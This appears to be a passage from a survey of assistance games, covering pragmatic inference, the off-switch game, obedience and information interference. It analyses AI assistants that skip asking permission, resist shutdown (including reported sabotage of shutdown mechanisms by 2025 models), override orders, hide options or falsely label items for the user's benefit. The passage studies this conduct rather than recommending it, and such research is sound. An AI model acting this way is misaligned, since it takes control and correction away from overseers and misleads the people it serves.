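An H0 who wants the wide shape must put a block at the side. An H0 who wants the tall shape can start with either block, and so puts one at the side half the time. When R1 sees a side block, Bayes' rule raises its probability for the wide shape from b to

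b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the new value is 1/3. R1 still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong structure. If the person starts with the top block instead, R1 assigns the tall shape probability 1 and adds the missing side block, which also completes the tall shape. The same thing happens whenever b is below 1/3, since 2b/(1 + b) is then below one half. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the formula already describes a perfectly rational one.

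H2 gets around this by considering that R1 might make mistakes. Take b = 0.2 and a moderately noisy R1 (with a rationality coefficient of 1). It answers a side block with another side block about 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block about 12% of the time. At one point gained or lost per block, H2 can expect these rewards:

| H2 wants | Starting at the side | Starting on top |
|---|---|---|
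| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

So H2 starts at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one, as described in the previous section. A side block then proves to R3 that the shape is wide, however small b was, as long as it wasn't zero.

This argument depends on the assumption that R1 sometimes makes mistakes. If it never did, then for b below 1/3 both starting moves would earn H2 the same reward under either goal, and the signal would disappear. As R1's assumed mistakes become rarer, the advantage of the right move shrinks exponentially, and the human has to be more precise to act on it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac take the limit of a perfectly rational human, for whom any advantage is enough. People might well reach the same convention by intuition, since the top block is the more distinctive choice, but the proof does not show that they would.

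As the previous section explained, one round of this reasoning solves a game if each goal has a distinct signal and sending it loses no reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such games *action-separable*. Their algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions, which is far less time than planning over every possible belief would take.

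The first condition requires at least as many human actions as goals, which rules out many situations. The office-supplies game fails it because it has three human actions and infinitely many values of θ. The game also fails the second condition, because at θ = 0.49 the human has to give up 0.02 to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work the case of signals that only partly identify the goal.

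### When the person isn't teaching

A pragmatic assistant draws stronger conclusions from each action, so it can go further wrong. Milli and Dragan prove that one kind of mismatch is never better than the other. Write U(human, assistant) for the expected reward of a pair. Then:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic assistant is the best response to a pedagogic human, so a literal assistant can't do better with that human. Second, a pedagogic human adapts to the literal assistant, and so does at least as well with it as a literal human does. Third, the literal assistant is the best response to a literal human, so the pragmatic one can't do better with that human. The human doesn't need to be fully rational, because the second step only requires that teaching does not make things worse.

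The block game shows how the ranking works. The following averages assume that b = 0.2 is correct and that neither robot makes mistakes in carrying out its policy:

| Human and assistant | Reward if wide (20%) | Reward if tall (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic, literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal, literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal, pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

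The last row is the lowest because a literal human who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot then infers that the human wants the wide shape and builds that instead.

Milli and Dragan also tested the two assistants on the paths that Ho and colleagues had collected from real people in the coloured-tile game. Each assistant had to guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant was less accurate with people who were just doing the task than the literal assistant was with people who were teaching.

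Surprisingly, the literal assistant also did slightly better with the people who were teaching, where the pragmatic assistant should have had its greatest advantage. The difference was not statistically significant, but the pragmatic assistant had no measurable advantage even though its model of teachers came from cognitive science and used parameters chosen to match human demonstrations.

Part of the reason seems to be that people vary in how they teach. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the participants asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mix of pedagogic and literal teachers, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. But the pragmatic assistant would still have been more accurate at 90%, so the real participants must have departed from the model in other ways too.

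A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teachers' moves much better than a model of either behaviour alone. However, an assistant that used the mixed model was no more accurate at inferring the teachers' goals.

Milli and Dragan show with a small example that predicting people's actions better can make inference about their goals worse. One model matches exactly how often people take each action under two goals, and another gets some of those frequencies wrong. The first gives the observed actions four times the probability that the second does. But the second gives the true goals a higher probability, about 0.15 against 0.125, because its error happens to offset an error in the assistant's prior, which treats the goals as equally likely when one is twice as common in the data. With the right prior, the first model would give the true goals the higher probability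 in this example. In practice an assistant's model of people and its prior may both be wrong, so improving only one of them doesn't guarantee better inference.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2023)* lists the result as one way a model of human feedback can be wrong. Language models seem prone to a similar error. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini models followed incomplete instructions from two speakers. One expected listeners to fill the gaps from context, and the other meant the instructions literally. With the first speaker, the models filled the gaps as intended between 89% and 98% of the time. With the literal speaker, Claude still filled gaps from context 92% of the time, GPT 79% and Gemini 70%, even after feedback suggested that this was probably a mistake. Filling gaps from context is a looser kind of pragmatic reasoning than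 Fisac and colleagues' fixed point, but the mismatch with the speaker is much the same. Some human participants also kept to the contextual reading and only became less confident.

### Average reward or control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This gives people more control over the outcome and makes the robot less likely to persist in a confident mistake.

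The block game supports their point about control. With the literal robot and b = 0.2, a person who wants the wide shape gets nothing, whatever they do. With the pragmatic robot, anyone who knows how it interprets the blocks can get either shape. The literal robot's better average with literal humans comes from ignoring the people who want the less common shape.

The average also depends on whether the robot's prior is right, and Milli and Dragan's proof assumes it is. Suppose the robot believes that 20% of people want the wide shape, when half do. With literal humans, the literal robot then averages 1.0 and the pragmatic robot 1.5. In this game, the pragmatic robot does better whenever more than a third of people want the wide shape. So a designer who distrusts the prior more than the human model has a reason to prefer the pragmatic robot, even for people who never think about teaching.

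But the reply does not overturn Milli and Dragan's result. Control helps only a person who knows, or can discover, which action sends which message. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's evidence is a set of theorems and a simulated block game with two goals and no penalty for signalling. Milli and Dragan's evidence comes from real people, but those people gave a demonstration and never saw what the learner inferred from it, so they could not notice a misreading and adjust.

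How badly a robot can misread a person's signals also depends on how closely those signals are tied to the task. Hadfield-Menell studies a game in which a human and a robot choose repeatedly among several slot machines, and only the human sees the payouts. The human can use their choices purely as a code for those payouts. If the robot knows the code, the pair can learn as efficiently as if the robot saw the payouts itself, but if it interprets the choices using a different code, it can do arbitrarily badly and may settle on the worst machine. In the cooking game, by contrast, a useful signal also has to help make the meal, which limits how badly the robot can misread it.

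These results favour a literal reading for one-off demonstrations from strangers, where nobody knows who is teaching. The case for a pragmatic reading is stronger when people can immediately see its effect and try something else.

### Teaching the teachers

Milli and Dragan suggest that helping people teach may be better than building assistants that infer more from what people do. A simpler assistant might perform better if people find it easier to understand.

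There is now some evidence that people can learn this skill. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) had 20 novices demonstrate tasks to a robot arm through a headset. Ten practised with visual cues for the path, grip and speed from which the robot learned best. The other ten practised the same amount without cues. Everyone then gave new demonstrations without cues. A separate robot policy learned from each person's new demonstrations.

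Policies that learned from the trained group succeeded more often, by an average of 63 percentage points at picking up blocks and by 55 points at a longer task. Two months later, without a refresher, the trained group's advantage was 24 points on a task with an obstacle and an average of 39 points with unfamiliar fruit.

Every demonstration in the original comparison completed its task, and the untrained people had no trouble picking up blocks, but the robot learned much less from watching them. The robot in this study copied movements and did not infer a reward, and experts had chosen the cues to suit it. Training people to reveal what they want may be harder, because it is not obvious what the cues should be when only the person knows the goal.

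## When an uncertain assistant accepts being switched off

When a person reaches for a machine's off switch, they also give evidence of what they want. A machine with a fixed goal has no use for that evidence and has good reason to keep the person away from the switch. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine doesn't need a programmed survival instinct to resist, because staying on helps with almost any goal.

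Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out what changes when the machine is unsure of the goal. Their game is a small assistance game in which R has one action in mind, worth U to H. H knows U, while R has only a belief about it. R moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, which earns U. This covers any way of bypassing H, such as disabling the switch.
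- Switch itself off, which earns 0.
- Defer, which means telling H about the planned action and waiting. H then allows the action, which earns U, or switches R off, which earns 0.

### Why deferring pays

Suppose H always decides correctly, allowing the action if U is positive and stopping it if U is negative. Deferring then yields the larger of U and 0, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. If R doesn't defer, it has to choose without knowing U, and the highest expected value it can get is max(E[U], 0).

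Deferring is never worse. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. The gain from deferring is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) = min{ E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)] }.

The first term inside the last brackets is the average benefit R would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the average harm it would do by acting at once. If R thinks U could be either positive or negative, both terms are above zero and deferring is strictly the best option.

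*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) presents an example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the result is 0. So asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking, because it avoids the 40% of cases in which Alice would have lost 20 on average.

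The argument still works when Rob is confident. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, which is only slightly better.

Rob has reason to wait only if Alice's answer is connected to U. If lightning switched him off 20% of the time while he waited, waiting would reduce the expected value of an action worth 10 to 8, and he would do better to act at once. The game also assumes that Alice knows what Rob is about to do and what it is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) relaxes this assumption by letting the two players see different things.

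### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth. In the first example, asking is then worth

18(1 − ε) − 8ε = 18 − 26ε.

Asking is better than booking as long as Alice is wrong less than about 31% of the time. In the second example, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob should stop asking if she is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. The more confident Rob is, the more reliable Alice has to be for asking to be worthwhile.

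People are probably more likely to get close decisions wrong than obvious ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting H allow an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β now means a less reliable person. With β = 10, Alice refuses a hotel worth 10 to her about 27% of the time, but one worth 30 only about 5% of the time. Over the range from −40 to 60, she is wrong in about 14% of cases. Asking is still worth 16.5, because she loses little from most of her mistakes. The same number of mistakes spread evenly over the range would reduce this to 14.4.

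If R's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′ is how quickly H's probability of allowing the action rises as U rises, and C is the event that H overrules what R would have done alone. The first term is what R gains because H's decisions depend on U. The second is the loss R would expect if H overruled it at random. When μ is 0, R has no preference between acting and switching off, so deferring is best even if H is only slightly better than random.

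Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and the particular formula for mistakes. H has only two choices, so any kind of irrationality can be described as some probability of picking the worse one. R needs to know how likely U is to be positive, the average of U when it is positive and when it is negative, and how often H is right in each case.

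If Alice wrongly refuses good hotels with probability ε₁ and wrongly approves bad ones with probability ε₂, asking in the first example is worth 18(1 − ε₁) − 8ε₂. If she approves everything, ε₁ is 0 and ε₂ is 1, so asking is worth 10, the same as booking without asking. Wrong approvals can therefore remove the benefit of asking, but asking is worse than booking only if she wrongly refuses some good hotels.

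Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows fairly well what it is supposed to do and the toddler is quite likely to stop a safe journey.

### When asking has a cost or the assistant is already sure

Asking also takes up Alice's time. If the time each question takes is worth c to her, asking in the first example is worth 18 − c, which is more than booking is worth until c reaches 8. In the second example, a c of 0.5 is enough to cancel the advantage of asking. If c is 5 and there is also a 10% error rate, the two losses together reduce the value of asking in the first example to 18 − 2.6 − 5 = 10.4, barely more than the value of booking.

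The table compares four beliefs that Rob might have. Where a row gives a range, every value in the range is equally likely. The last two columns treat mistakes and costs separately.

| Rob's belief about U | Best without asking | Asking, no mistakes or cost | Error rate at which the gain is gone | Cost at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 50% | 12.5 |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% | 8 |
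| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% | 0.5 |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

In the last row, Rob is certain, so asking gains nothing even if Alice never makes a mistake, and any mistake or other drawback makes asking worse than booking. The mean is still 10, the same as for the range from −40 to 60. A machine that can learn nothing more about its reward can use the average, as the robot does on its turn in the paperclip game. An off switch that a person controls gives the machine a way to learn more, so using only the average here removes its reason to defer.

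In the original game, R starts with a belief about H's preferences. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), H first sends R a set of choices, and R uses machine learning to estimate H's preferences from them. For example, for several pairs of butter amounts, H says which makes the better risotto, and R estimates how much H would like any other amount. R can then cook a new recipe, keep to the old one, or let H decide. H chooses with some random error, which matters most when the two recipes are almost equally good.

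The results are much the same as in the original paper. If the human makes no mistakes, deferring is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. If the human makes mistakes, deferring is never the best option for a robot that is certain what the human wants. For a robot that is unsure, the best option depends on the probabilities and payoffs. If sending a message lowers the payoff, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes.

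Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which R learned from 30 error-prone comparisons. They tried four ways of estimating H's preferences from the same comparisons. The version of R that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, because it had no way to represent uncertainty. The other three versions kept some measure of their uncertainty and made similar decisions. The researchers conclude that designers should not build assistants on models that give only point estimates, as standard neural networks do.

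That is a demanding requirement for a powerful system. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as mainly an analytical tool, and said that building the systems of the time as solutions to such games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk. The methods available then could not track the kinds of uncertainty that a truly advanced system would have to.

Designers also can't solve the problem by making R as unsure as possible. An assistant that ignored everything it knew about Alice would always be willing to ask, but it would keep asking about the wrong hotels. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, R was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when R had more actions to choose from.

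### When obedience costs value

An assistant that can learn from past orders may sometimes do better by disobeying a new one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which H gives an order in every round and R decides whether to follow it. H knows θ but sometimes gives a poor order. Suppose Alice has chosen quiet hotels for years and then clicks on a noisy one by mistake. A blindly obedient assistant would book it, but one that has learned her tastes could book the quiet hotel next door.

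Milli and colleagues prove that an assistant that updates its belief by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected reward does at least as well, on average, as a blindly obedient one. The two behave identically only if H never makes a mistake, so a designer who insists on blind obedience to a fallible H gives up some value. Over time, the learning assistant comes to follow an order only when it is the best one. It can eventually add more value for a less reliable person, but it takes longer to learn that person's tastes.

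The proof assumes that the assistant's model of people is right. Suppose Rob's model includes price and location but not noise, and Alice orders a quiet hotel that is more expensive and further away than the alternative. No combination of preferences for low prices and short journeys explains her order, so Rob treats it as a mistake and books the other hotel. In the researchers' simulations, assistants whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blind obedience. Assistants whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blind obedience.

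An assistant can also test itself for missing features if it estimates θ by *maximum likelihood*, which means picking the θ that makes the orders it has seen most probable. After a single order, it picks a θ for which that order was right, if one exists. The assistant obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

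Milli and colleagues recommend that designers work toward assistants that judge which orders to follow, but err on the side of obedience until the models improve.

### Whether deference can be guaranteed

The calculations with mistakes show that uncertainty alone does not guarantee deference. Neth makes this point against Russell's hope for provably beneficial AI. The original result assumes that Alice's answer always reveals what she wants, but Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If misleading answers are possible, however rare, Rob can be confident enough in a plan that asking is not worth it.

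Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes an agent's decisions worse on average. The theorem assumes that the agent can use the information as it likes, whereas an assistant that defers has to accept the person's answer.

The difference matters in the second hotel example if 2% of answers are misleading. Asking and then complying is worth 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking. If Alice refuses, there is an 84% chance that she doesn't want the hotel. But booking it anyway is still worth 2.8, because she would lose only 5 on average if she doesn't want it and would gain 45 if she does. Rob has no objection to hearing Alice's answer but will book the hotel whatever she says.

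Neth also questions whether Rob would want the information. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update by Bayes' rule. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Real machines also have to approximate Bayesian updating, because exact updating is in general too slow. Neth argues that an agent that assigns even a small probability to updating wrongly will sometimes do best to avoid information.

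If Rob has good grounds for being 90% sure, a refusal from Alice may well be a mistake, so Rob could be behaving sensibly. Neth grants this when Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down the correct reward, and the correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down. Wrong priors, and assistants that have nothing left to learn, raise further problems.

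Neth refutes the claim that an uncertain assistant *always* defers. He doesn't establish how often real assistants would fail to, although he notes that people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time. The stakes also matter. Not asking about a hotel does little harm, but Neth also considers Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If an assistant were confident enough to carry out that plan without asking, it could not undo the result.

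### When people can't rank the options

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reply to criticisms like these in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They say that their model already allows for human error, and that assistants with only approximate Bayesian updating did well in the simulations. They also argue that people have no reason to lie to an assistant that serves them, although someone who could foresee their own mistake might gain by misleading it. These replies make deference more plausible in practice, but they don't restore the guarantee, because the result for an unsure assistant and an error-prone person still depends on the model's numerical values.

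The paper's main contribution is to question a different premise, that people can always rank their options. Suppose Alice cares about comfort and money. Compared with staying at home, the hotel scores 30 for comfort and −20 for cost. If she gives comfort a weight of w and money a weight of 1 − w, the hotel is worth 30w − 20(1 − w), or 50w − 20, so she approves it when w is above 0.4. If the weight varies from day to day around 0.4, she may approve the hotel on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday.

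Alice hasn't misjudged either the comfort or the cost. But an assistant that assumes she has a single scale of value will conclude that she makes random mistakes, and if it is also certain of its estimate, it will never defer to her. The researchers note that the preference data used to train chatbots usually has this flaw, because raters have to pick one of two answers even when they can't say which is better.

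Their remedy is to let people say that they can't rank two options, and to have the assistant learn several utility functions instead of one. They prove that no other option then beats deferring, as long as H makes no mistakes. This result is weaker than the original theorem because acting at once may also be unbeaten when one option is better for comfort and another for cost. The comparison then leaves the assistant undecided.

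Benavoli and colleagues no longer rely on uncertainty alone to make an assistant accept being switched off. They cite experiments in which models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Giving the assistant a finite bonus for obeying shutdown orders fails if there are enough unfinished tasks. If the bonus is 100 and each unfinished task is worth 30, the assistant will shut down with three tasks left but resist with four. An infinite bonus makes every obedient plan equally good, so the assistant has no reason to choose good work over bad.

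They therefore propose a *lexicographic* ranking, in which the assistant first compares plans by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and considers the tasks only to break ties. No amount of unfinished work can then outweigh an order to shut down.

With this ranking, the assistant obeys because a designer wrote the rule in, regardless of what it believes people want. The proposal also assumes that people don't make mistakes about the shutdown instruction itself, on the grounds that it is simple enough for anyone to understand. But a toddler could press the shutdown button in a car built this way, and the car would stop wherever it was. Benavoli and colleagues answer that the surroundings have to make shutdown safe, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. If nobody can take over, the system needs some other way to reach a safe state.

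## When the human and the assistant see different things

In the 2016 model, θ is the only information that the human and the assistant don't share. But an assistant that has just read a large codebase may also know that its next change will break something, while the person in charge doesn't.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives each player a separate, partial view of the world. The moves are the same as in the original off-switch game, there is no penalty for asking, and H is perfectly rational.

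### Deleting files

H wants to delete some files, and R has some code for the job. H knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. R knows whether the code is legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
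|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | 5 |

Suppose R always waits. H knows the row but not the column. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so H stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so H allows it. The pair then averages (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

H's answers are right for modern code but wrong for legacy code. H stops legacy code on version 1.0, where it would work, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. R observes whether the code is legacy or modern, but not the version. Running legacy code without asking is worth 1 on average, while asking first is worth −0.5. In the best joint plan, R therefore runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

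So R sometimes bypasses H, even though H reasons perfectly, because H lacks a fact that R has. If R could tell H which kind of code it had, H could decide correctly every time and the average would be 2. In general, R can always defer without loss if H knows everything R knows, or if R can tell H everything it has seen. R never needs to ask H if it already knows everything H knows.

### Why better information can reduce deference

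It would be natural to expect R to ask more often as H learns more. A variant of the game shows that this can fail. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If H can see only the first digit of the version number, H stops the code on both 1.x versions and allows it on 2.0. R does best by asking about both types of code, and the average is 1. If H can see the whole number, H stops the code on 1.0 and allows it on 1.1 and 2.0. R now runs code A and asks only about code B, which raises the average to 4/3.

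H has to give the same answer for a given version whichever code it is, and more is at stake with code B. Once H can tell 1.0 from 1.1, H's best answers are always right for code B but wrong for code A on both versions. R therefore makes the decision itself when the code is A, rather than leaving it to H.

Giving R less information can have the same effect. Suppose R offers to fix a programmer's bugs. A novice gains 2, 3 or 4 if there are few, some or many bugs. An expert loses 4 if there are few, loses 1 if there are some, and gains 2 if there are many. If R can see how many bugs there are, it asks first unless there are many. If R can't tell "some" from "many", it goes ahead without asking in both cases, because that is worth 2 on average and asking is worth only 1.75. So when there are some bugs, it skips a question that the better-informed R would have asked.

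More information never lowers the payoff of the best joint plan. It changes which sets of situations the pair can single out for action, and reaching the best set may take more or fewer questions. Giving R more possible messages can also make it defer less. In one family of games where R has three possible observations, it always defers when it can send no message, defers arbitrarily rarely when it has two messages to choose from, and can again always defer when it has three.

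A designer therefore can't count on getting more deference by giving the human a better dashboard or the assistant less information. The examples prove that these changes can fail to increase deference, but how often they would fail in practice is an open question.

### When nobody reads anything into a question

If R asks only about modern code, H can infer from the question that the code is modern. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how much can depend on whether the person makes this inference.

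A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf at speed, and its sensors show that a bracket is giving way. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. To her, the grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, or 49 on average. If she treats a question from the robot as routine, she will approve the grab. The robot can predict this, and asking would lower the payoff by 100, so it goes ahead without asking, despite the hazard.

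If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it at once. The robot isn't sure that she is the kind of operator who would object, but asking is worthwhile if the probability that she is exceeds 100/840, or about 12%, and in the example it is 50%. Tong concludes that designers should make questions credible, for example by keeping them rare.

Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. A robot that could also cancel its own plan might avoid the accident without the operator's help. Over repeated rounds, the operator could learn from accidents or from noticing when the robot asks, but in Tong's analysis the first hazardous grab still happens.

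If H ignores what a question from R implies, giving H more information can even lower the payoff. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives an example with three equally likely situations. The action is worth 1 in the first and −4 in the third. In the second, it is worth either 2 or −3, depending on something only R sees. If H can tell all three apart, H stops the action in the second, where it averages −0.5, and the pair averages 1/3. If H can't tell the first two apart, H allows the action in both, R switches itself off whenever the −3 is possible, and the pair averages 1/2. An assistant that could choose what H sees would therefore have a reason to withhold information.

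### Three reasons to interfere

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that have this choice. In its general model, each player gets private observations over time and can take actions that affect what the other sees. These games are as hard to solve as general Dec-POMDPs, because θ is no longer the only private information.

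An action *interferes* with H's observations if R has another action that has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives H strictly more information. "Strictly more" means that H could reproduce the less informative observation by discarding or scrambling part of the more informative one, but not the other way round.

An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere when both players play optimally. Suppose R installs some software with a 50% chance of success, on a machine that keeps no logs by default. H then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without logs, H does best by not running it, and gets 0. If R turns logging on first, H runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the optimal assistant turns logging on and reveals its own failures.

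When R has private information, optimal play can require R to interfere with what H observes. Suppose H asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics processors. R knows which versions are compatible with H's other software but can communicate only by removing entries from the list. The optimal R removes every incompatible version, so H can pick any version left and be sure that it works. Every optimal pair of policies requires these removals, even though H then sees a shorter list than the true one. H plays optimally throughout and doesn't need to know that R edits the list.

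This is consistent with the principle that free information never makes decisions worse, because an H who knows R's policy learns from the edited list which versions are compatible, and the full list would not reveal that. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference, if one judges interference by what H can learn when it knows R's whole policy instead of by R's single actions. R also has no need to remove entries if it can send H everything it knows, although reading messages takes time and people may misunderstand them.

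R may also interfere with what H sees to find out what H wants. Suppose H has to choose between two computers for a job, one with an ordinary Intel processor and one with an ordinary AMD processor. H cares a little about the brand and much more about whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs). R will later have to choose between GPU machines and ordinary ones for H. If H picks the preferred brand now, R learns nothing about GPUs. So R falsely labels one of the machines as a GPU machine and watches which one H picks.

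In the formal version, H's choice is worth up to 1 and R's later choice up to 10. If all preferences are equally likely, honest labels give an average score of 1 + 5 = 6, because R has to guess later. The false label gives 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. H could remove the incentive to use the false label by choosing a computer as a code for the GPU preference, but people are unlikely to do that without an agreement. The incentive also disappears if H can tell R the preference, as long as R can send messages too. Emmons and colleagues note that asking is reasonable for one decision but cumbersome for many.

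The third incentive comes from human error. H has to choose between two options for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7. R can show H the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which option is better. H follows the same exp(βQ) rule as the simulated humans in Fisac and colleagues' cooking task, known as the Boltzmann model. With β = 1, the results are:

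| What H sees | Apparent value of the better option | Chance of picking the worse one | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual page | 1 or 7 | 27% or 0.1% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The optimal R shows the summary. This helps because H doesn't find out when the choice matters little, and so never gets careless. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long page is easier to misread, which is plausible, but the calculation doesn't include page length. But when H makes more mistakes, at β = 0.5, the manual page is better, by 3.71 to 3.52.

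### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulate a game in which hiding products can both help and hurt H. Each of five products has two scores drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. H sees only the first score. R sees the second score of some or all products and can hide products from H. H then picks among the visible products, favouring high first scores. Hiding a product with a poor second score keeps H from choosing it, but its first score may have been high enough to make it a good choice.

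The averages for three extreme cases are easy to calculate. An "informed" R sees all five second scores, an "uninformed" R sees none, and a "careful" H always picks the highest visible first score.

| Products hidden | Careful H, informed R | Random H, informed R | Careful H, uninformed R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
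| 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

An informed R should hide two or three products from a careful H and four from an H who picks at random. Hiding four amounts to making the choice for H. An uninformed R should hide nothing from a careful H. The simulations show the same pattern in the cases in between. When H was almost random, hiding four products was best even though R knew only two of the five second scores.

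### Whether a shared reward rules out deception

Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games "remove incentives for deception" because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward and not on human feedback. They do remove one important motive. Under RLHF, an assistant can earn a better rating by hiding an error, while in the logging example hiding one only deprives the pair of a useful experiment. But an assistant with exactly the right reward may still have reasons to control what a person sees, and in the example with the two computers it tells H something false.

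Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because H can still form calibrated beliefs if H knows R's policy, meaning that things H considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Interference leaves such an H less certain but not systematically wrong. Most people don't know their assistant's policy, though, and anyone who takes the GPU label at face value has a false belief.

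Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, argues that a sender can deceive a receiver for the receiver's benefit, but that giving information that is useful but ambiguous shouldn't count as deception. Roughly, on this account, a deceptive sender exploits a response that would suit a different situation. The false GPU label fits this account, since H picks the machine as if it had GPUs. The edited list and the summary don't, because H's response suits the situation H is in. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, points out that some theories class even perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive, and treats this as a problem for those theories.

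Because the shared reward defines people's interests, the assistant has no motive to mislead them against those interests, but it can still have a motive to mislead them for their own good. All the interference that Emmons and colleagues study benefits the human, and it could do harm only if one of their assumptions failed.

The reward might be incomplete. Most people would object to the false label even if it led to better choices later, but the assistant will give honesty no weight if the designers leave it out of the reward. The false label gains 4.5 points, so an optimal assistant would not use it if the reward penalized false labels by more than that.

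R might also be wrong about what it knows. Suppose its readings of the second scores were pure noise, but R trusted them and assumed that H was choosing at random. R would then hide four products and expect an average of 1.33. With a careful H, the pair would get 1.00, whereas they would have got 1.33 if R had hidden nothing.

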